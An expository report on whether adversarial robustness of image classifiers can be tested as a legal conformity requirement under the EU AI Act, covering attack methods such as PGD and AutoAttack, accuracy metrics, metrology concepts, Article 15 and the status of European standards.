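# Testing adversarial robustness as a legal conformity requirement

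## What adversarial robustness is and what a conformity test must deliver

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and to resist such inputs. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must show through a procedure called conformity assessment that the system complies.

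Suppose a provider declares that its image classifier will correctly label at least 60% of a stated set of test images, whatever changes an attacker makes to them, as long as no pixel value moves by more than 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A public authority must be able to confirm or refute that declaration. Inspectors routinely do this for shop scales by checking them against a known weight, and a second inspector would normally reach the same verdict. Whether a comparable test is possible for a classifier under attack depends a good deal on exactly what the provider has promised, and the field's terms for such promises are ambiguous.

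### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or crafted to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. *GF-Score* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness class by class, traces the research to Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, who showed that changes too small for a person to notice could mislead a neural network.

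Making one is usually a matter of search. In the best-known method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker starts from the original picture plus a little random noise. The attacker then calculates, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and moves each value a small step in the harmful direction. Any value that has strayed beyond the permitted change goes back to the limit, and the cycle repeats. In symbols, with x for the picture, α for the step size and Π for the operation that pulls the picture back within the limit:

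xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(gradient of the model's error at xₜ) ]

The result often looks like the same photograph with a faint grain.

The "permitted change" is part of the threat model, which states the assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture can always change the label. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the threat model allows, measured by a specified distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on combining attacks for evaluation, uses four distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, ℓ0 is the number of values that change, ℓ1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and ℓ2 is the straight-line distance. The provider's declaration above uses ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255. It therefore does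 not cover a small bright sticker in the corner of the picture, which changes only a few pixels but by much more than 4/255.

The two standard levels of attacker access are white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its parameters, and can calculate the gradients that PGD needs, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. A white-box attacker can also do everything a black-box attacker can, so a score from black-box testing alone tends to overstate the product's robustness. The auditor in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) has white-box access as well as the training data and training procedure, which is a lot to ask of a company that regards all of these as trade secrets.

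*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, also counts attacks during training as part of robustness. An attacker may poison the training data or plant a backdoor that a particular pattern later triggers. A test that makes small perturbations to the finished model's inputs is not designed to find either, and the provider's declaration concerns only attacks on the finished model.

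### Robust, attacked and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every change within the budget. For each image one takes the worst outcome anywhere in the budget, scoring 1 if the label is right for every permitted change and 0 if a single permitted change breaks it. Then one averages over the test images. For a classifier f, test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a distance d:

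robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ the minimum, over all x′ with d(x′, xᵢ) ≤ ε, of 1 if f(x′) = yᵢ and 0 otherwise ]

Robust accuracy is an average of worst cases. It is the accuracy that remains against an attacker who always finds the worst permitted change, however hard that change is to find. Its formula does not include the attacker's knowledge or resources.

The minimum cannot be found by trying every permitted picture, because there are too many. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value may move by up to 4 whole steps in either direction, it has nine permitted settings, and the number of permitted pictures can reach 9 to the power 3,072, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

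An attack tries a few carefully chosen examples of the permitted alterations to an image. If the model misclassifies one, it is not robust on that image, and anyone with access to the model can confirm this by feeding in the altered image. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. Attacked accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a particular attack, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy for the same inputs.

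Certification works from the other side. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the correct label. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a robustness certificate as a rigorous lower bound on the local robust radius, which is the distance from an image to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. An image without a proof may still be perfectly robust, since verifiers run out of time or work with approximations that are too loose. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which such a proof exists, thus cannot exceed robust accuracy if the guarantee holds:

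certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states in its report of its experiments that accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, is never below certified accuracy. If it were lower on the same images and budget, either the proof would be wrong or the attack would have exceeded the budget. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* makes the related point that a valid counterexample inside an image's certified radius contradicts the guarantee.

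In an invented example, a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 test images right when nobody interferes. The authority's attack breaks 270 of those, leaving an attacked accuracy of 65%. A verifier proves 480 images safe, which gives a certified accuracy of 48%. The remaining 170 images have survived the attack but have no proof. The attack would refute a declared accuracy of 70%, and the verifier would confirm one of 45%, but the provider declared 60%, which the authority can neither refute nor confirm. A stronger attack that broke another 60 images would refute the declaration, while 120 more proofs would confirm it. Running the same attack for another month and finding nothing new would do neither.

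Published papers do not always distinguish between these terms. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the percentage of test samples that a model classifies correctly under adversarial attacks, and then measures it with PGD, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack. The result is attacked accuracy, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. This usage is common and does little harm among specialists, who understand what was measured. In a declaration of conformity it would matter, because readers would mistake the upper bound for robust accuracy itself. *Adversarial Frontiers* criticises AutoAttack for offering no way to tell whether a high score reflects a strong defence or a weak attack.

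Even the true robust accuracy is an average over images, so it doesn't show how robustness varies among them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that a figure of 90% at ε = 4/255 gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. It proposes an audit that searches for those samples and treats a failure at a smaller perturbation as more severe. Robustness can also vary between classes. *GF-Score* scored 17 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that "cat" was consistently the most vulnerable class, while "automobile" was the most robust in 10 of the 17. The models with better overall scores tended to have wider gaps between classes. An authority that cared about one class would have to write the requirement for that class.

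### Noise, weather and worn cameras

A classifier also encounters changes that nobody intended, such as a dirty lens, fog or a new model of scanner. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of robustness under the AI Act, follows the literature in separating natural robustness from adversarial robustness. Natural robustness concerns changes that arise by themselves where the system operates, while adversarial robustness concerns deliberate manipulation. Which kind matters depends on the product. In the paper's example, resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

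A laboratory can test robustness to random noise by sampling, because the noise has a probability distribution. It can draw 10,000 noisy versions of an image, count the errors and work out how far the count is likely to be off. An attacker chooses the noise instead of drawing it at random. Suppose that one noise pattern in a billion within the budget gives an image a wrong label. A test with 10,000 random draws has about one chance in 100,000 of hitting such a pattern, so the image will almost certainly pass, even though it counts as zero when robust accuracy is calculated. A good result on noise is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack. Resistance to attack is also not reliable evidence of robustness to disturbances such as fog, which can change a picture by far more than 4 steps per pixel.

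### What an ordinary conformity test looks like

Legal metrology, the branch of law that deals with measuring instruments, has long had to answer the authority's question. Thiel (2025), of PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, argues in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology* that AI supervision can draw on legal metrology's experience with structures such as independent assessment bodies and market surveillance. Thiel cites an estimate that the two European directives on measuring instruments apply to 345 million instruments sold each year.

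The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), formed by eight international organisations, maintains the two basic texts of metrology, the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). It also wrote a companion guide on conformity decisions, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reissued as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). One example in that guide is a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 g and 1,000.5 g with a standard 1 kg weight on the pan. The inspector measures the property, compares the result with the requirement, and decides what to do. The guide lists these three operations for any such test.

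Simple as it looks, the check rests on several things that somebody had to establish beforehand.

A measurement needs a measurand, which JCGM's VIM defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". For the scale, the measurand is the indication under a 1 kg load. How fully a measurand must be specified depends on the accuracy wanted. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current text of the GUM, illustrates this with a steel bar about a metre long. One can give its length to the nearest millimetre without mentioning temperature, but for the nearest micrometre one must state the temperature and air pressure, and perhaps how the bar rests on its supports, because otherwise the length has no single value at that precision.

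A declaration of robustness needs the same treatment. The robust accuracy of a particular version of a classifier, on a particular set of images, under ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255, is a measurand because it has a single definite value, even though nobody may know it. "Resists crafted inputs" is too vague to be one. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), on which voting ran from April to July 2026, allows for such a measurand, since it treats ratios and counts as quantities with the unit one, and robust accuracy is a ratio of counts. The choice of what to count, which Tamponi and colleagues call the "robustness of what", remains open. In a video filter for children, letting a harmful clip through is worse than blocking a harmless one, while a shop that wants to catch thieves may accept false alarms, so plain accuracy may suit neither.

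The quantity measured may also differ from the measurand. In the VIM's example, somebody wants to know the length of a steel rod at 20 °C but measures it at 23 °C. The rod is slightly longer at that temperature, but the result can be corrected because the rate at which steel expands is known. An attack-based test has a similar problem. The authority wants robust accuracy but measures attacked accuracy, which is equal or higher. No similar correction is available here, because the size of the difference depends on attacks that nobody has tried yet.

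### Methods and laboratories

The inspector's procedure also needs validation, for which the reference text is ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. INAB, Ireland's national accreditation board, defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a method fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. INAB expects validation for methods that a laboratory has designed itself, standard methods used outside their intended scope, and changes that involve new technology. A rendering of the standard's clause, *7.2.2 Validation of Methods*, lists techniques including comparison with other validated methods, comparison between laboratories, and evaluation of uncertainty based on the theory of the method and practical experience with it.

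Showing that a test method is fit for one use does not show that it is fit for another. JCGM's VIM entry *validation* gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which may also be validated for human serum. Similarly, a set of attacks that works well on small photographs of cats and cars would need new evidence before a laboratory used it on fingerprint images. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory that changes a validated method to determine the influence of the change, and to validate the method again if the change affects the original validation. This requirement is harder to meet, because a rigorous tester will often use an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence under test, which amounts to changing the method for each product.

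Comparison with another validated method requires that such a method exist. Metrologists call it a reference measurement procedure, which JCGM describes as a procedure accepted as fit for judging how true the results of other procedures are. No such procedure exists for most classifiers of practical size. For small networks, the verifier in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* is a candidate. It performs complete verification, which means that with enough computing time it would determine whether the network is robust on each image, and certified and robust accuracy would then coincide. The time needed can be impractically long, but where it is not, testers could use the verifier to measure how much a given attack overestimates robust accuracy.

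### Uncertainty and agreement

No reading is exact, and under the JCGM guide a measurement result is complete only when it includes a statement of its uncertainty. JCGM's VIM defines *measurement uncertainty* as a parameter that characterises the dispersion of the values attributed to a measurand, based on the information used. For the grocery scale, some of that dispersion comes from small variations between readings and some from the "1 kg" weight, which is only close to 1 kg.

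The GUM distinguishes random error from systematic error, and attacked accuracy contains both. Random error has an expected value of zero, and more observations usually reduce its effect. Systematic error remains however often the measurement is repeated, and testers correct for it if they recognise it and can quantify it. In attacked accuracy, random error comes, for instance, from the choice of test images and the random starting points of the search. The attack's weakness adds a systematic error that always favours the product and whose size is unknown. A margin of "plus or minus 2 points" that reflects only the random error could therefore be calculated correctly and still mislead badly.

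Repeatability is the agreement between results under the same conditions, which JCGM's VIM entry *repeatability condition of measurement* lists as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, over a short period of time. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when conditions differ, and JCGM lists these conditions as different locations, operators and measuring systems. Some product law requires reproducibility. In Britain, *The Measuring Instruments (Cold-water Meters) Regulations 2006* (2006) require close agreement between successive measurements when the place or the user changes and everything else stays the same, with differences that are small compared with the maximum permissible error. Laboratories estimate how closely a method's results agree by running collaborative studies. The ISO 5725 series, including ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and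 precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), sets out the designs for these studies.

The title of that series distinguishes between trueness and precision. Precision is how closely results agree with each other, and trueness is how close their average comes to a reference value. Two laboratories that run the same weak attack with the same software and random seed may agree to the last decimal place, yet both may report a robust accuracy that is 30 points too high. A laboratory can detect this kind of error in a scale by weighing an object of known mass, but a classifier has no known robust accuracy to compare against.

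### The decision rule

If the inspector's scale shows 1,000.4 g with an uncertainty of 0.2 g either way (the figures are again invented), the reading is inside the limit of 1,000.5 g, but the true indication might not be. The inspector may accept a scale that does not conform, which OIML calls the consumer's risk, or reject one that does, which it calls the producer's risk. Somebody has to decide in advance how to divide these risks between consumers and producers, for example by setting the pass limit for readings slightly inside the legal limit.

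A decision rule does this. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) quotes the ISO/IEC 17025 definition of a decision rule as one that describes how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states conformity with a specified requirement. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, explains why a simple acceptance criterion, such as "pass if the reading is within limits", cannot define a valid decision rule on its own. This makes sense because a laboratory whose readings were good only to within 5 g could apply the same criterion and issue the same certificate. ISO/IEC 17025 does not prescribe one rule for all cases because none would fit the whole range of tests.

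A bare pass mark for robustness, such as "attacked accuracy of at least 60%", has the same defect. It doesn't specify how strong the attack must be or who bears the consequences if a stronger one is discovered a year later.

### Four answers

There are four broad answers to how, or whether, an authority can test adversarial robustness in this way. The first is to fix a set of attacks, run it on every product in the same manner and set a statistical pass mark, so the law would regulate accuracy under those attacks. The second is to accept only mathematical guarantees, so a provider may declare no more than a verifier can prove. The third, used in smart card certification, is to rate a product by the attacker it withstands, scoring the time, skill, knowledge and equipment that a successful attack takes. The fourth is to drop the score and require a documented process, in which the provider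 records the threats it considered, the attacks it tried and what it did about the failures.

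## What the EU AI Act requires and which standards exist

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't specify which of these four answers applies. It sets no perturbation budget, list of attacks or pass mark. It leaves that detail to European standards, and those most relevant to attacks on AI are still unfinished.

Only high-risk systems have to comply. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices, if those laws also require an independent assessment. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant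 risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The duties below probably all apply to a classifier that identifies people by their faces, but none apply to one that sorts holiday photographs.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 15(1), the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of a high-risk system must each reach an "appropriate level", and the system must perform consistently on all three over its whole lifecycle. Article 15 gives no figure for the appropriate level. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist with the question of what numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness.

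Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the required level of robustness depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art, and that some risk may remain as long as it is acceptable. On that reading, a classifier with a robust accuracy of 60% could comply in one use and fail in another, so even a perfect laboratory measurement might not establish whether the system complies. The meaning of "consistently" is also unclear. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in the chosen metric over time might count as consistent, but the Act does not specify how low, and some variation is unavoidable.

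Paragraph 2, which comes closest to ordinary metrology, requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities". This duty is fairly weak, because it applies only "as appropriate" and has no deadline. The paragraph also doesn't suspend the provider's obligations until a method exists. The recruitment checklist allows for this by having providers check whether EU-approved benchmarks exist, and whether their design leaves room for new ones. Paragraph 2 mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, although "any other relevant performance metrics" may be wide enough to include it. The omission matters because the Act treats attacks as a cybersecurity problem.

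Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use, but Article 15 has no matching requirement for robustness. Article 13 partly fills this gap. It requires the instructions to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system and which users can expect, together with known circumstances that could affect it. Annex IV requires the technical documentation, which authorities can read but customers normally cannot, to record the metrics used to measure robustness. The provider must therefore report on robustness but may choose the metric. It could state "Attacked accuracy of 65% under PGD at ε = 4/255" in the instructions, but Article 13 does not seem to rule out the vaguer "Tested for resilience to manipulated images".

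The choice of metric can change the ranking of products. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between clean and altered data, where a smaller drop is better. The classifier in the earlier example fell from 92% to 65% under attack, a drop of 27 points. A second classifier that fell from 70% to 60% would drop only 10 points and rank as more robust, even though it would be less accurate under attack.

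Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or in its environment. The permitted means include backup and fail-safe plans. Systems that keep learning after sale need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs and distort later learning.

Only paragraph 5 deals with attacks. Under this paragraph, a high-risk system must be resilient when unauthorised outsiders exploit its weaknesses to change what it is used for, what it outputs or how well it performs. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, "model flaws" and adversarial examples, which the Act describes as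 "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

### Adversarial robustness is cybersecurity in the Act

The Act's term "robustness" can mislead readers familiar with machine learning. Nolte and colleagues interpret "robustness" in the Act as protection against unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" as protection against intentional ones. On this reading, what machine-learning researchers call adversarial robustness belongs mostly under the Act's cybersecurity requirement, and what they call natural robustness corresponds to its robustness requirement.

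The drafting history supports this reading. The 2019 ethics guidelines from which the Act grew included resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's later White Paper also placed it under robustness. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27, part of the non-binding preamble, still includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance under technical robustness. The EU's Court of Justice gives weight to recitals, so this wording could affect how the Act is interpreted. The AI Act also differs from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose definition of a cyber threat covers accidents as well as attacks.

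Dividing the problem by intention makes sense for lawyers but is awkward for testing, because the same image can produce the same error with or without an attacker. For example, if bright tape on a sign makes a classifier misread it, the failure falls under paragraph 4 when the wind blew the tape there and under paragraph 5 when a vandal put it there.

The two paragraphs may also demand different levels of protection. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks, from which Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard for attacks. They attribute the difference to a provider having more control over faults in its own system than over attackers who keep changing their methods. They add that nobody can anticipate every attack, so the Act cannot sensibly require complete resistance. That seems right to me, but the inference from the wording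 is less secure.

A court could equally read an unqualified duty to "be resilient" as the stricter requirement, and the question is unsettled because the duties do not apply yet.

Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while most research tests models. Besides the model, a system may include a camera, image-cleaning software, a database and a human operator's screen. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires assessing each component and then aggregating the results. They do not provide a formula, and a simple one is unlikely to work for attacks. An attacker who knows that a filter screens the inputs will look for a picture that both passes the filter and fools the model, so multiplying the filter's score by the model's does not give a score for the whole system.

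### Who does the testing

In most cases the provider assesses conformity itself. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include education, employment and law enforcement, Article 43 prescribes "internal control". The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act and then declares conformity, without involving an outside body.

Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) face stricter rules. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, providers of these systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess the provider's quality management and technical documentation. Annex VII allows the notified body to demand further tests or carry out its own.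 The body can obtain the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. A white-box attack such as PGD needs those parameters, so the notified body can run this more informative test only as a last resort.

AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43, a manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept this condition. Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles or, since the amendment,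 to machinery, which are in a separate part of Annex I. Legislators are to write corresponding requirements into the laws for those sectors.

The lack of standards therefore affects companies differently. Without standards, a company that sells face recognition must have its system assessed by a notified body, and some manufacturers lose the option of assessing themselves. A company that sells recruitment software assesses itself whether or not standards exist, but without them it has no agreed method for doing so.

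Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body but write in a personal capacity, doubt that procedures borrowed from other product laws suit AI. They argue that this approach produces a risk classification that neglects AI-specific risks. They wrote before the 2026 amendment, which changed details of the procedures but kept the approach. They also report a common objection from other scholars that notified bodies are private organisations under contract to the companies they assess.

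Public authorities mostly get involved after a system is on sale, through market surveillance. National authorities do most of this surveillance. The amendment makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, with exceptions that include the products in Annex I. The Office is also responsible for systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and examine data. If a system it supervises needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the tests and must entrust them to notified bodies.

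An authority can therefore legally investigate a declaration of 60%, but it has no agreed procedure for doing so, and the provider can dispute its choice of attack, budget and test images.

### What a harmonised standard would change

A harmonised standard could settle much of that dispute in advance. The European Commission describes how such standards are made in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, whose committees write the text. It then assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with essential requirements in the legislation and technical details in the standards.

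Providers may show compliance by other means, but most will want to rely on the presumption of conformity because it spares them an argument about what "appropriate" means.

The committee would make the technical choices. According to the Commission, it checks whether a standard matches the law and the request, but may not otherwise interfere with the technical content. If a standard fixed ε at 4/255, the Commission could refuse to cite it because it protected people too little, but could not change the value to 8/255 itself. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. This would be one way to deal with a standard whose prescribed attacks had become too weak, but only if somebody objected and the Commission decided to act.

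The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), is addressed to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations for general and electrotechnical matters, which run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The request lists ten subjects, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate entries. The robustness standard must cover paragraph 4 of Article 15, and the cybersecurity standard must cover paragraph 5. A test for adversarial examples may therefore appear in the cybersecurity standard rather than the robustness standard.

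The standardisation request is more precise about accuracy than about robustness or cybersecurity. For accuracy, the standards must require providers to select and declare metrics, and to measure and validate them reliably. For robustness and cybersecurity, the specifications must "comprehensively cover" the relevant paragraph, but the request contains no equivalent measurement requirement. A general clause does call for testing methods and objectively verifiable criteria, but only "where applicable". The same part of the request permits specifications based on technology, process or methodology, so a standard could prescribe a documented process instead of a score.

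The request defines the state of the art as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, which does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. Attackers can use a method from a preprint published last week, so a standard limited to settled methods will tend to lag behind them.

### The route through the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider may also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements. Under Article 12 of that law, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council copied this rule into the AI Act to make it more visible, and stated that the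 relation between the two laws should not change.

A declaration that deals only with access control and security updates would not cover adversarial examples. If the declaration does cover them, the manufacturer still needs evidence that the system resists them, so the same testing problem arises under the other law. Nolte and colleagues mention a similar route through certificates under the Cybersecurity Act, which also count only for the requirements they cover.

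### New dates, partly because standards were late

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", adopted on 8 July 2026. Annex III systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The reasons in the preamble include the late standards, late guidance and member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities.

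A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the cut-off date may keep selling that type without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Two classifiers with the same weakness could therefore be on sale at the same time, with only the newer one subject to Article 15.

The standards organisations have missed several deadlines. The Commission's first request for standards, from 2023, had a deadline of 30 April 2025. The second request moved the deadline to 31 August 2025 and expires on 28 February 2027.

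### Where each standard stands

CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in a draft called prEN 18229-2. DIN, the German standards body, recorded that project in May 2025 in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists 6 January 2026 as the end of the comment period. On 4 August 2026, DIN opened separate projects for accuracy, as Part 4 of the series, and robustness, as Part 5. The Part 5 project began almost a year after the deadline for the finished standard, and its entry that month listed no draft.

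References to Part 2 as a robustness standard can mislead, because its subject has probably changed. In November 2026 DIN still listed it under the title "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract described a standard on transparency. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the harmonised standards arrive. The guide refers to Part 2 in its earlier form.

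The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope repeats the list of attacks in Article 15(5), including adversarial examples, and covers organisational and technical solutions. According to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The planned date had been 27 August 2025.

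One of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, had been published by September 2026, according to a list of JTC 21's main standards on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025) gives 30 October 2025 as the start of the enquiry, so the stages from enquiry to publication took less than a year. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would appear in spring 2027, before the duties begin but after the request expires. This is a rough guess, since a standard on attacks may well provoke more disagreement than one on quality management. The Commission would also still have to assess and cite the standard. The Luxembourg list does not show prEN 18285, the planned standard on conformity assessment, as published.

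The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, had reached the Draft International Standard stage by March 2026. Its companion, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods, which include mathematical guarantees. Neither gives a presumption of conformity by itself. The Commission's request allows European standards to build on international ones, but only where they are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach.

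### Who writes the standards

The membership of a committee matters if the committee decides what level of resistance is appropriate. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not see which interests the experts represented. In August 2025, the Commission told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

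In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them, but she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparent procedures. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

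The Court of Justice held in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards. If a standard prescribed a fixed set of attacks, it would therefore be hard to keep them from providers, who could train their models to withstand those attacks and little else.

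## The case for a fixed set of attacks and a statistical pass mark

Supporters of a fixed test can accept that providers would train for it and still argue that an imperfect test is better than none. In their view, a law that names no measurable quantity encourages providers to write documents for the authority to read, and neither side necessarily learns how often the product fails.

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) made this argument in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, while the AI Act was still a draft. They work at a software research centre in Hagenberg, the University of Linz and the testing company TÜV Austria, which has a commercial interest in more testing. They objected that the draft demanded a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality. They wrote that a conformity assessment that creates false trust is "at best naive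 and at worst grossly negligent". The final text of Article 15 still sets no numerical requirement.

Their illustration is a knife developed the way machine-learning models are. Its makers trained it on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. It then fails on one variety of apple and on unripe melons, and it hardly works outside the kitchen. A buyer would want to know how likely the knife is to fail during cooking in an ordinary European household, and only a test on randomly chosen vegetables can measure that.

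Nessler and colleagues therefore ask for three things. The first is a "technical distribution", a written recipe for drawing a random case from the intended use, precise enough that outside engineers would all understand it the same way. For a medical system, it would specify the X-ray machine and how staff position the patient. The second is a minimum performance, which the provider derives from a risk analysis. The third is a test on freshly drawn cases that nobody involved in training has seen. They compare this to the randomised trials that test whether a drug works.

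TÜV Austria and the University of Linz have also outlined a certification scheme, which begins with low-risk applications. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the catalogue of requirements is not public, so other auditors cannot use it. That would be a serious defect in a legal test, because a second laboratory could not repeat the procedure without access to it.

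### Tests that work by convention

Many product tests measure something that exists only by agreement, and their results are useful mainly because everyone runs the same test. In a Rockwell hardness test, a laboratory presses a diamond cone or a hard ball into metal with a set force and measures how deep it goes. Different tips give different scales, and none of them is the "true" hardness. Laboratories test fire doors in a furnace that follows a standard temperature curve, although no real fire follows it exactly.

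Legislators could treat robustness in the same way and define the required quantity as accuracy under one particular attack program. A weak attack would then no longer cause measurement error, because the test would no longer be meant to measure robust accuracy. However, the result would show only how a product performs against known attacks run in a known way, and buyers may well read more into it.

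### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack is the obvious candidate for such a program. Croce and Hein (2020) designed it to run without decisions by the tester, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. With ordinary PGD, for example, the tester chooses the step size, which heavily affects the results, and a provider that tests its own product has little incentive to find the most damaging value. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence on the images that a classifier labels correctly.

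The set begins with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The attack makes 100 moves, starting with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. It checks its progress at fixed checkpoints, the first after 22 moves. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint increased the model's error, or if it left the step size unchanged at the last checkpoint and has not found a higher error since. After halving, it resumes from the image that has produced the highest error so far.

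This first run uses cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, which is known to make some models look robust when they aren't. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. If its maker multiplies all the scores by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the classifier appears so certain that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

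Croce and Hein's remedy is to run Auto-PGD again with a different measure of error, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

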